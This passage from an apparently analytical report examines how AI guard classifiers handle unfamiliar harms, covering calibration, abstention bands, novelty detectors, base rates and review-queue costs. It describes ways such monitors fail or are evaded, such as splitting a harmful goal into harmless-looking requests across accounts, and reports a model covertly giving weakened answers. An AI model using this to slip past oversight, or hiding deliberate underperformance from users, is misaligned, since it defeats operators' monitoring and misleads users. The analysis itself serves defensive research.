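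Another experiment by Islam and Surdeanu supports this explanation. They hid the words that their guard had marked as most suspicious and reran it. When they tested a guard trained on Aegis 2.0, Nvidia's safety dataset, on prompts from that dataset, its F1 fell from 86.5 to 66.7 with one word hidden and to 40.4 with three. The effect was smaller on WildGuardMix, where the F1 of a guard trained on that dataset fell from 87.1 to 77.0 with three words hidden. At least on some data, then, the verdict depends heavily on a few words, and a new kind of harmful request may not contain similar ones.

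The comparison is limited because AgentHazard differs from ordinary chat prompts in form as well as in how openly it states the harm, and some guards perform poorly on unfamiliar formats even when the harm is plain. Its harms are also not new, since data theft and sabotage are long-established categories. Together, the two studies suggest that whether a guard flags a request depends more on the request's resemblance to known harms than on whether its topic appeared in training. A guard will often flag a new family of requests that resembles known harms and miss one that resembles ordinary work. Low-confidence abstention can add most for requests between these two cases, but neither study shows how many there are.

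### Errors with and without confidence

Both studies report only verdicts, but whether abstention catches an error depends on the score the guard gave the prompt. Suppose a guard misses 55 of 100 copyright prompts. If it gives most of the 55 a probability of harm between 0.2 and 0.5, a system that abstains in that range will send those prompts to reviewers. If it gives most of them 0.0001, abstention will miss them, though the F1 score will be the same.

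Researchers have studied guards' confidence mainly through expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right, and average the gaps. A score of 0 is perfect. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that calibration on plain harmful requests varied widely between guards. On jailbreaks, the guards were generally worse calibrated when judging prompts than when judging replies, possibly because a jailbreak changes the prompt more than it changes the reply.

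In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured how often guards were wrong with more than 90% confidence on benchmarks kept out of the training of their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. Some of the most accurate guards made many such errors. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 guards at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its average calibration error was 13.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for LLaDA-Guard. When the team revealed prompts a little at a time, several guards jumped from a low probability of harm to near certainty after a single suspicious phrase.

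LLaDA-Guard works differently from most guards. It hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. Its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe).

The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns this difference, s, into a probability of harm. The subtraction discards information that could help find new harms, because a text that is hard to reconstruct under either assumption is probably unlike the training data. Log-likelihoods of −40 and −45 differ by 5, which gives a 99.3% probability of harm. Log-likelihoods of −400 and −405 for a text of the same length give the same probability, although the model assigns that text far lower likelihoods. An operator could keep the two likelihoods and use them as a separate novelty score,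 but Lek and colleagues do not test this.

### Confidence on unfamiliar formats

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a classifier is unsure about a harm it was never taught, but it tested guards on familiar kinds of harm in unfamiliar formats. One of its test sets, ATBench, contains records of AI agents using tools. In the other two, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, the guard must judge whether some behaviour breaks a policy that comes with the input.

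Existing guards did badly on the three unfamiliar test sets. The smallest Qwen3Guard had a calibration error of 40 to 49 points on them, compared with 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and replies. On ATBench its F1 was 9.8, so it missed nearly all the unsafe records. If about half the records are unsafe, it was right about half the time, and a calibration error of 49 points means it was almost certain of nearly every verdict, including the wrong ones, which would make abstention useless.

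These figures depend a lot on how researchers read a guard's output. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, Pham and colleagues report a calibration error of 4.5 points for this guard, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8. Much of the gap may arise because Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict mode, which counts its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe.

Pham and colleagues then trained their own guard. They took 1,000 safety examples and rewrote each in several formats, including conversations and records of agents at work. The training rewarded the guard for treating different versions of the same example alike, and included a calibration penalty that was heavier for overconfidence than for underconfidence. To test abstention, they used examples in the training formats to choose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of cases. They then applied that threshold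 to the unfamiliar test sets, and repeated the procedure with a version trained without the calibration penalty.

| Test set | Share decided, no penalty | F1 on decided cases, no penalty | Share decided, with penalty | F1 on decided cases, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 87.5 | 73.3% | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 79.9 | 78.4% | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 85.4 | 75.9% | 82.3 |

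The version without the penalty is the best evidence for low-confidence abstention. Its confidence fell on the unfamiliar test sets, so it abstained on 58% to 66% of cases instead of the intended 20% or less. It mostly abstained on cases it was more likely to get wrong: its F1 was 66.0 across all ATBench cases and 87.5 on those it decided. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with errors of 25 to 38 points, but a threshold can still work when a guard is far too confident overall, as long as the guard is slightly less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

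Pham and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty because it leaves far less work for reviewers. That makes sense for handling known harms in new formats. For finding new harms, the extra abstentions without the penalty could help, because a developer could see from a sudden rise in the abstention rate that the traffic had changed. Training a guard to keep its confidence steady across formats may weaken that signal. It is unknown whether such a guard would also stay confident about a new kind of harm.

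The result may not carry over from new formats to new harms. An agent's tool records look different from a chat prompt on the surface, and a guard may react to that difference alone. A plainly worded request for a new kind of harm lacks that surface difference. Pham and colleagues list new safety domains as a separate kind of unfamiliar input, but they do not test these domains and explicitly make no claim about them.

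### The missing test

A search found no studies that withheld a harm family from a guard's training and then reported the guard's confidence on that family. Islam and Surdeanu withheld topics but did not report confidence. Pham and colleagues reported confidence but changed the format rather than the harm. Faulkner and colleagues used separate models to estimate whether a guard was right. They withheld datasets from those models, not from the guards, and did not use the guards' own confidence.

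The experiment would take little work, because a researcher could repeat the topic-exclusion test and record the scores as well as the verdicts. The scores would show what share of the withheld requests the guard flags, what share falls in the review band, and what share it confidently passes. The researcher would also need to know what share of ordinary requests falls in the band. If 20% of the withheld family and 2% of ordinary requests do, a request from the withheld family is ten times as likely to reach a reviewer as an ordinary one. If the figure is 2% for both, abstention finds the withheld family no faster than reading requests at random.

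Violence is a poor test topic, because the underlying language model was trained on a lot of text about it and related harms remain in the guard's training data. Copyright is better, and a harm that became possible only after the language model's training ended would be better still. The researcher should also include requests that look like ordinary work, since a guard's confidence on openly harmful prompts is weak evidence of how it would score less obvious ones.

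## Is an unusual request a harmful one?

A novelty score can reveal a new kind of harmful request only if such requests look different from past harmless ones, and if harmless requests rarely look just as unusual.

Both conditions follow from Bayes' rule. Let p_h(x) be the density of harmful requests at x, meaning how common requests like x are among harmful ones, and let p_s(x) be the same for today's harmless requests. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, the probability that x is harmful is

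π · p_h(x) / (π · p_h(x) + (1 − π) · p_s(x)).

A detector trained only on safe data estimates p_old(x), the density of harmless requests when the developer collected the sample, and gives x a high score when p_old(x) is low. It doesn't estimate the current density of harmless requests or the density of harmful ones. Its scores still rank requests by their probability of harm if harmless traffic has not changed and harmful requests are spread evenly over all possible requests. Otherwise, it can miss harmful requests that resemble ordinary work and raise false alarms on new kinds of harmless request.

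### Harm or source?

Most tests of Trust The Typical do not check whether the detector responds to harm or to unfamiliar text. In most tests, Ganguly and colleagues took the harmless examples from the same general instruction datasets as the training data, and the harmful examples from the benchmark. For OffensEval, the detector therefore had to separate offensive social-media posts from requests such as "summarise this article". A detector that recognised only the style of a social-media post would score almost perfectly, even though it would flag every harmless post too.

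A researcher could settle the matter with a control that takes the safe half of the test from OffensEval and Civil Comments, which also contain posts that annotators judged harmless. The table shows the sources of both halves in six of the published tests, with results for the support vector machine version.

| Test | Harmless half | Harmful half | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | General instructions | Social-media posts | 0.994 |
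| Human resources | General instructions | Policy violations in human resources | 0.998 |
| Study-question jailbreaks | General instructions | 46 disguised requests | 0.978 |
| XSTest | General instructions | Short, plain questions | 0.580 |
| OR-Bench | OR-Bench | OR-Bench | 0.934 |
| HH-RLHF | Replies people preferred | Replies people rejected | About 0.5 |

The detector did best on test sets whose harmful and harmless halves also differ in style or subject. XSTest uses different sources too, but its questions read more like ordinary instructions, and the detector did little better than chance on it. The other version of the detector scored 0.679 on XSTest, while DuoGuard, a guard trained on labelled harm, scored 0.842.

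In the test on WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it had a harm label or was adversarial, so flagging a harmless question worded like a jailbreak counted as a correct detection. The AUROC of 0.888 on the human-labelled part therefore partly measures the detector's undisputed ability to find strange wording, rather than its ability to find harm.

### How far the harder tests answer this

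OR-Bench provides the best evidence against the objection, because its harmless prompts sound dangerous and the harmful and harmless prompts come from the same benchmark. The detector can tell harmful prompts from those that merely sound alarming, but only after training on the benchmark's own safe prompts. A developer can collect safe prompts for kinds of innocent request that already exist, but not for kinds that have yet to appear. LlamaGuard also had a lower published error rate on this test, 14.8% against 22.2% for the better version of the detector.

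The results from the specialist domains are a weaker reply. Ganguly and colleagues added harmful prompts about code, cybersecurity, education, human resources and social media, but no harmless prompts from the same fields. The near-perfect score for human resources could therefore come from a detector that recognises harm or from one that flags all questions about dismissals and salaries as unusual.

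The language tests have the same gap, since they change the language of the harmful prompts but use the same harmless prompts each time. Unfamiliar language alone can't explain the results, because the detector did as well on harmful prompts in English as on those in other languages. But the results don't show how it would score a harmless question in Korean.

Another result suggests that the score responds to subject matter. When the safe set contained only mathematics, nearly every method tested separated mathematics almost perfectly from philosophy, literature and cooking. That is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on topic, but an off-topic request, such as one for a recipe, is not necessarily harmful.

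The 46 jailbreaks remain the most interesting counter-evidence, because their creators wrote them to look like innocent study questions. The detector was trained on 1,250 prompts from one dataset, Dolly, and the harmless half of the test also came from Dolly. Testing it on real students' chemistry questions would show whether it had detected the disguised harm or only flagged prompts from outside Dolly.

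Chen and colleagues tested their local-sparsity detectors more fairly. Their safe data include harmless examples from two of the three benchmarks that supplied the unsafe data, and the tested model's refusals of attacks from the third. The detectors therefore could not succeed just by recognising a benchmark, which makes their average AUROCs of about 0.90 more convincing than higher figures from tests that took safe and unsafe data from separate sources. Some doubt remains because the safe data also include school mathematics and programming exercises, which are easy to tell from hateful text. For the attacks, the detector also reads the end of the model's reply, so it may be responding to whether the model refused.

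### Innocent traffic changes too

Harmless requests become unusual for ordinary reasons. A software company releases a new product, and thousands of people ask about its new error messages. An AI developer opens its service in another country. A hospital buys access for its toxicologists, who routinely ask about lethal doses. These changes need not affect how often people misuse the system, but they all produce requests in regions where p_old was close to zero.

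The detectors of Chen and colleagues wrongly flagged new harmless text from two sources. One was HellaSwag, a test in which a model must choose the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene. The other was a set of conversations in which people ask an assistant for help, which is close to how most chatbots are used. The team set the threshold so that the simpler detector flagged 5% of familiar safe examples. The table shows that detector's results at this threshold before any correction.

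| Model | New harmless text flagged | Unsafe text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 0.4% |

On five of the six models, the detector flagged a larger share of the new harmless text than of the unsafe text. Its detection rates were higher in the main experiment, at 26% to 68%, possibly because that experiment gave three kinds of harm equal weight, whereas this one pooled all unsafe examples. The weighting does not affect the false alarm rate. The correction, which needs a small set of labels, reduced that rate to at most 4.1%.

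Chen and colleagues warn that an operator who receives complaints about false alarms may loosen the threshold, and the detector will then miss more real harm. They conclude that, at least while traffic is stable, an uncorrected detector used alone could leave a system less safe than a well-calibrated classifier trained on labelled harm would. They do not recommend replacing such classifiers with label-free detectors.

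To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose novelty scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar harmless requests, 1.5 for a new harmless kind and 2.5 for harmful requests. The new kind grows to a fifth of harmless traffic, and the operator raises the threshold until the detector again flags 5% of harmless requests.

| Threshold | Familiar harmless flagged | New harmless flagged | All harmless flagged | Harmful flagged |
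|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 5% | 44% | 13% | 80% |
| 2.31 | 1% | 21% | 5% | 58% |

The harmful requests have not changed, but the detector now misses 42% of them instead of 20%. The new harmless users are still 21 times as likely as the others to be flagged.

The operator could instead add the new harmless requests to the reference set. This stops the false alarms but also makes nearby harmful requests look typical. For example, once the set contains a hospital's questions about lethal doses, a poisoner's question has many close neighbours.

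### Over-flagging at the launch of Claude Fable 5

The launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how over-flagging hurts users in practice. Anthropic built these classifiers for harms it had already named, so the launch does not test novelty detection. But the users who lost access were doing specialised work that most users never do, much like the users a novelty detector would flag.

The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the share must have been far higher for biologists and chemists, given how broadly the classifiers blocked their fields. Anthropic said at launch that it was no longer sure blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. It promised a trusted access programme to give some biomedical researchers the model without those safeguards.

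Benchmark results also suggest large differences between kinds of work that the average doesn't show. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The older model could probably have answered many of these questions, so the lower score may count blocked questions as wrong. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

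Another safeguard affected AI researchers and was at first invisible to users. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would also hurt people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

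Telling users when a classifier has fired matters for accuracy as well as trust, because they can then report mistakes. If the system secretly weakens its answer instead, users just see a poor answer.

When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after US export controls had forced it to suspend the model, it added the classifier that blocks the technique reported by Amazon's researchers. The company acknowledged that this classifier flagged more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. The August revision of the biology classifier reduced false alarms, which Anthropic expected to help mostly with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

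Anthropic could make that repair by rewriting the classifier's rules, because it knew what the classifier was for. A novelty detector has no such rules, so its operator can only change the threshold or the sample of safe requests, and either change can make the detector miss harmful requests.

### Harm assembled from ordinary requests

The opposite failure occurs when a new harm involves no unusual request. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research. An attacker can also split the work into steps that are each harmless on their own. Guard models missed most of the AgentHazard tasks built this way, even when they were given every step. A detector that scores one request at a time never receives all the steps together.

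In the shopping-agent scheme, a user could make three separate requests, asking how such agents read a product page, asking for a product description, and asking for a test of which descriptions sell best. Online shops make all three requests every day, and only the purpose that connects them is harmful. If the user sends them from separate accounts, even a review of one account's full history will miss the scheme.

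Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it retains traffic for 30 days because the most sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. The company was defending a policy that many business customers found hard to accept, and it gives no figures for how common such misuse is. The reasoning is still sound, because no detector can connect requests that the operator has already deleted.

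Scoring whole accounts for novelty would again make harmless behaviour look suspicious. Suppose a service receives 200 kinds of request, and each account has a 5% chance of making any given kind, independently of the others. Only one account in 8,000 then makes a particular three kinds of request, so that combination looks suspicious. But an account that makes ten kinds of request has 120 combinations of three, all equally rare. Real choices are not independent, since people's jobs and hobbies tie them together, but most accounts will still contain some rare combination. A useful detector has to judge what a combination could achieve as well as how rare it is.

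Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards analyses a rolling window of business customers' traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that it entered public beta in November 2026. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, and flags go to their own staff without Anthropic's employees needing to review them. This protects confidential work, but it could slow the discovery of new harms. If ten companies each see one odd case, none of them may recognise a new harm family, and Anthropic's reviewers may never see the cases together.

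## What rarity does to abstention thresholds and review queues

A suspicious-looking request can still have only a tiny chance of being harmful, because that chance depends on how common the harm is as well as on the request's wording. A new harm family usually starts out rare, so even its most suspicious requests may fall below the review band.

### How much evidence a rare harm needs

If π now stands for the base rate of a single harm family, Bayes' rule in odds form is

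η(x) / (1 − η(x)) = π / (1 − π) × p(x | harm) / p(x | innocent).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more common requests like x are in the harm family than in innocent use.

If one request in a million belongs to the family, the prior odds are about one to a million. To reach a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, a request needs a likelihood ratio of about 52,600. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a review, the abstention band starts at a probability of 0.001, and reaching even that takes a likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

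| Base rate | Ratio needed for η = 0.001 | For η = 0.05 | For η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 53 | 250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5,260 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 52,600 | 250,000 |

Few features of a text provide evidence that strong. A phrase that appears in half of harmful requests and in one in 100,000 innocent requests has a likelihood ratio of 50,000, which is slightly too low to reach 0.05.

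When harmful requests are very rare, even a flag from a good detector is weak evidence of harm. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes HERALD, a detector that tracks signs of harm through the layers of a language model. Averaged over seven sets of harmless prompts, it wrongly flagged 1.1% to 1.4%, depending on the model. Even if it caught every harmful request, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 90, which would raise the chance that a request is harmful from one in a million to about one in 11,000. The average also includes code and mathematics prompts, none of which HERALD wrongly flagged. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions closer to everyday use, it wrongly flagged 2.9% to 6.1%. A very high score would be stronger evidence than a bare flag, but to make harm likely, such scores would have to be extremely rare among harmless requests.

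These calculations also assume that somebody knows how requests in the new family are worded. A classifier trained without examples of them will usually miss some of the evidence they contain.

### Scores from balanced training data

Guard developers train on far more harm than live traffic contains, since a sample of ordinary traffic would include hardly any. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests starts from odds of one to one, so its scores are much too high for live use. If π_train is the share of harmful examples in the training data, the correction is

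live odds = classifier's odds × π/(1 − π) × (1 − π_train)/π_train.

The table applies it to a classifier trained on equal numbers.

| Classifier's score | Chance of harm if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | If 1 in 1,000,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.99998 | 98% | 4.8% |

Suppose an operator skips the correction, sends requests scoring between 0.2 and 0.8 to reviewers, and blocks everything higher. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the reviewers see requests with a 0.025% to 0.4% chance of being harmful, and the system blocks some requests that are 99.6% likely to be innocent.

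An operator who derives thresholds from costs needs the correction, but one who reviews a fixed share of requests can skip it because, with two labels, it doesn't change the order of the scores.

Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers often balance their data because a disease is rare. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of one popular balancing method, Goorbergh and colleagues found in 2022 that balanced training made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class. Balancing did not improve how the model ranked patients, and moving the threshold would have improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms just as much. Carriero and colleagues extended this to other kinds of model in 2025 and found that recalibration could not always correct the probabilities.

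The formula is exact only if balancing changes the share of each class and nothing else. Randomly discarding harmless examples meets that condition, but SMOTE doesn't, because it creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. In a test in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), applying the formula to a model trained with SMOTE slightly increased its calibration error, from 0.090 to 0.096. Recalibrating on real held-out data fixed the problem. This matters for guard models because their developers often generate harmful examples with a language model, which changes what the "harmful" class looks like as well as its size.

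Training on unbalanced data has the opposite risk. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cites work by Wallace and Dahabreh showing that models trained on such data underestimate the probability of the rare class, even when their overall calibration looks good. A guard model with this error would score rare harms too low to reach the review band.

### The review queue

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 belong to a new harm family. The classifier abstains on 0.5% of requests, or 50,000, including 6 of the 10. If reviewers read 50,000 requests at random instead, they would find one from the new family about every 20 days. Abstention therefore finds 120 times as many as random review, but only about one in 8,300 requests in the queue belongs to the new family. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing the queue would take 52 people working full time, and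 each would see such a case about once in nine working days.

In general, if the classifier abstains on a share a of all traffic and a share k of the new family, reviewing abstentions finds k/a times as many requests from that family as reviewing the same number of requests at random. The family makes up a share πk/a of the queue, where π is its share of all traffic. The table shows how these results vary.

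| Share of traffic reviewed | Requests reviewed per day | Reviews per new case if 2 of 10 reach review | If 6 of 10 do | If 9 of 10 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 830 | 560 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 8,300 | 5,600 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 83,000 | 56,000 |

An operator can't set the number of requests reviewed and the number of harmful requests caught separately, because widening the abstention band raises both. If widening it from 0.5% to 5% of 10 million requests raises the catch from 6 to 9, reviewers read another 450,000 requests to find three more cases, or 150,000 for each.

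Six in ten may be too optimistic. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. It also found that guards can miss more when a harm falls outside those their documentation covers. These figures are for long-known kinds of harm, which should be easier to catch than new ones, though they don't measure abstention.

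Reviewers can find a new family by reading only a sample of the queue. If they read a random 1,000 of the 50,000 each day, they will find a case about every eight days. If they sampled 1,000 requests a day from all traffic instead, finding one would take nearly three years. Even modest abstention can greatly shorten the wait for a first example if it catches most of the new family and reviewers recognise the case as new.

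A stronger model could also read the queue first. If it had the same 1% false-positive rate as Claude's self-assessment, it would mistakenly pass about 500 of the 50,000 requests to human reviewers. If it also recognised five of the six new cases, about one in 100 of the requests passed to reviewers would be a new case. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a model that shares the classifier's blind spots could discard all six.

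Benchmarks made up mostly of harmful prompts distort estimates of queue length as well as precision. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a guardrail on 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and reports the share of prompts that the guardrail sends for a second check. A system that sent on 60% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones would send on 45% of those 970 prompts, but only about 2% of traffic in which one request in 1,000 is harmful. To estimate the length of its own queue, an operator therefore needs separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts.

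### Counting each class equally

Chow's rule minimises errors over all requests, so a family that makes up one request in a million barely counts. One response is to change what the system minimises. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, worked out the best way to abstain when every class, or group of classes, counts equally. (Narasimhan also led the work on the combined rule for label doubt and unfamiliarity.)

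Let r(x) = 1 mean that the system abstains, and let G_1 to G_K be the groups. The aim is to minimise

(1/K) · Σ_k P(h(x) ≠ y | r(x) = 0, y ∈ G_k) + c · P(r(x) = 1).

The sum adds each group's error rate, counting only the requests the system decides. Dividing by K gives the balanced error.

Suppose a classifier misjudges 10 of 990 harmless requests and 5 of 10 harmful ones. Its ordinary error rate is 1.5%, but its balanced error is the average of 1% and 50%, or 25.5%. Abstaining on one of the misjudged harmful requests leaves 4 errors in 9 harmful requests and lowers the balanced error by 2.8 percentage points. Abstaining on a misjudged harmless request lowers it by only 0.05 points, yet Chow's rule treats the two abstentions as equally valuable.

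Chow's proof also relies on deciding each request separately, which is no longer possible. Each abstention leaves fewer requests in its group, so each remaining error in that group counts for more. In the example, abstaining on a correctly classified harmful request would raise the balanced error by 2.8 points, because the classifier would be wrong on 5 of 9 harmful requests instead of 5 of 10.

The optimal system gives the label with the highest value of η_y(x)/α_y, and abstains when

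max_y η_y(x)/α_y < Σ_y (1/α_y − μ_y) · η_y(x) − c.

Here α_y is K times the share of all traffic that belongs to y's group and gets a verdict. Dividing by it boosts rare labels. The adjustments μ_y keep those shares at the right level. The right-hand side depends on all the label probabilities for x, so two requests with the same highest probability can have different thresholds.

With only the labels "harmful" and "safe", the rule reduces to one fixed threshold for each label. If 0.1% of decided requests are harmful, "harmful" becomes the preferred label once η exceeds 0.001, instead of 0.5. With c at 0.2, few abstentions and no μ adjustments, the review band runs from about 0.0004 to 0.6. If harm becomes ten times rarer, the lower edge also falls tenfold, so a request needs no more evidence than before to reach a reviewer.

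Using the balanced error removes the effect of the base rate but heavily burdens ordinary users. A request enters the abstention band even if it is somewhat less suspicious than average, so the review queue could include much of the traffic. Without reviews, the system would block every request more suspicious than average. The balanced error gives equal weight to wrongly blocking 1% of all harmless requests and missing 1% of a tiny harm family. An operator who disagrees with that weighting should set the penalties directly.

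Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rule on image collections in which some classes had many examples and others few. They called a class rare if it had at most 20 training images, and gave the rare and common groups equal weight. The table shows the area under the curve of balanced error against abstention rate, so lower is better.

| Image collection | Share of images in rare classes | Chow's rule | Chow's rule after balanced training | Balanced rule |
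|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3% | 0.509 | 0.359 | 0.292 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 0.409 | 0.213 | 0.205 |
| iNaturalist | 12% | 0.131 | 0.111 | 0.108 |

On ImageNet, Chow's rule scored 0.685 on the rare classes (lower is better), which implies about 0.133 on the common ones. With the balanced rule, the worse-off group scored 0.248 and the other 0.162, so the rare classes gained a great deal and the common ones lost a little. Balanced training followed by Chow's rule achieved most of the same gain, although Narasimhan and colleagues prove that this combination isn't optimal either. Chow's rule still had the best ordinary error rate.

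These results don't carry over directly to the search for new harms, because balanced error covers only the cases a system decides. If a system abstains on nine requests from a rare family and mislabels the tenth, its error rate on that family is 100%, even though reviewers have seen nine examples. Castro, da Silva and Silva (2025), in *Efficient Methods for Selective Classification under Balanced Error Rate*, found a more extreme case when they simulated sets of 50,000 cases, a tenth of them from the rarer class. When one of their rules decided fewer than about 35% of cases, those decisions included fewer than 50 rare ones. They left such results out as unreliable, but a team looking for rare cases would have found nearly all of them in the review pile, along with most of the common ones.

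### A separate threshold for each label

A simpler remedy keeps Chow's rule but gives each label its own threshold, to allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, proposed a stricter threshold for a label whose estimates are too high and a looser one for a label whose estimates are too low. A guard that is overconfident about "safe" could return that label only when its estimated probability is above 0.9995, but return "harmful" at 0.8.

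Their method starts with thresholds so low that the system never abstains. It then repeatedly tries raising each threshold and keeps the change that adds the most accuracy per extra abstention, until it reaches the highest abstention rate the user allows. They tested it with two classifiers that had to distinguish sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots in satellite-style images of English farmland. At abstention rates up to 20%, separate thresholds for each class gave both classifiers higher accuracy than a single threshold. But they chose the thresholds and measured accuracy on the same 5,820 pixels, which favours five thresholds over one.

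Thresholds for each label can also be set without stating costs. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (Zhang and Hu, 2013) chooses them to maximise the mutual information between decisions and true labels, which measures how much a decision reveals about the label. This automatically gives more weight to the rare class. Castro and colleagues suggest a simpler method, abstaining on the same fraction of cases in each predicted class. On tissue images with one tumour image for every nine others, it was the only method whose balanced error kept falling as it abstained more, reaching almost zero when it decided 5% of cases.

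If a guard abstained on the least certain 5% of its "safe" verdicts and the least certain 5% of its "harmful" ones, it would send reviewers mostly "safe" verdicts, because there are so many more of them.

### Abstention and gaps between groups

A classifier can do badly on rare groups even within a single label. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading clue usually predicts the label. In one, a mention of Christianity is a clue to whether an online comment is toxic. The classifier does well on most cases but badly on the group for which the clue predicts the wrong label.

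On all five datasets, abstaining at low confidence raised average accuracy. On photographs of celebrities, it lowered accuracy for the worst group, because the classifier was wrong more often in that group when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On toxic comments, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

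Jones and colleagues explain this through the margin, which equals the classifier's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Abstention removes cases with margins near zero. In an invented example, margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for a common group and on −0.5 for a rare one. The system abstains when confidence is below 1.

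| Group | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy on decided cases | Share abstained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 97.7% | 99.8% | 16% |
| Rare | 31% | 18% | 62% |

Abstention widens the accuracy gap between groups, but a case from the rare group is four times as likely to reach a reviewer. Anyone looking for new harms should therefore measure how often each group reaches review, as well as how accurately the classifier labels the remaining cases.

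In a more recent test on text, abstention failed to catch some errors. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model to spot toxic comments in a dataset from news sites, where 8% of the comments were toxic. When the model abstained on the least certain 30%, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Its error rate on comments that mention white people had been 19.9 percentage points higher than on comments that mention no identity group, and after abstention the gap was still 11.4 points. The model was confident in many of the remaining errors. For example, it gave a plain description of somebody's skin as white a 0.91 probability of being toxic.

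The model's average calibration error was 0.013, but it was 0.144 on the 83 comments assigned to the group that mentions Jewish people. Estimates from small groups are noisy, but the error was clearly higher in every group Surana measured than on other comments. Good overall calibration is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a rare group.

The two studies disagree about a remedy called group DRO, which trains the classifier to reduce its loss on whichever group is doing worst. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group after this training, but in Surana's experiment the error rate on decided comments rose as the model abstained more. Surana had to slow the method's adjustments, and comments that mention no group still received 83% of the weight, so the training may not have worked as intended. Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight also led the model to score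 some harmless comments above 0.99 for toxicity, which the ordinary model never did, and no review band would catch those.

Toxic comments are a familiar harm, and Surana's high-confidence errors were mostly false alarms. The balanced rule still appears to be untested on guard models.

### A family with no examples

All these remedies need labelled examples of the rare group. The algorithm of Narasimhan and colleagues estimates α by counting how many labelled examples of each group the system decides. For a family with no labelled examples, the count is zero and the weight 1/α is undefined. The classifier also has no probability for that family to multiply by the weight. Separate thresholds can't be set for a family without a label, and extra weight in training has no effect if there are no examples to weight.

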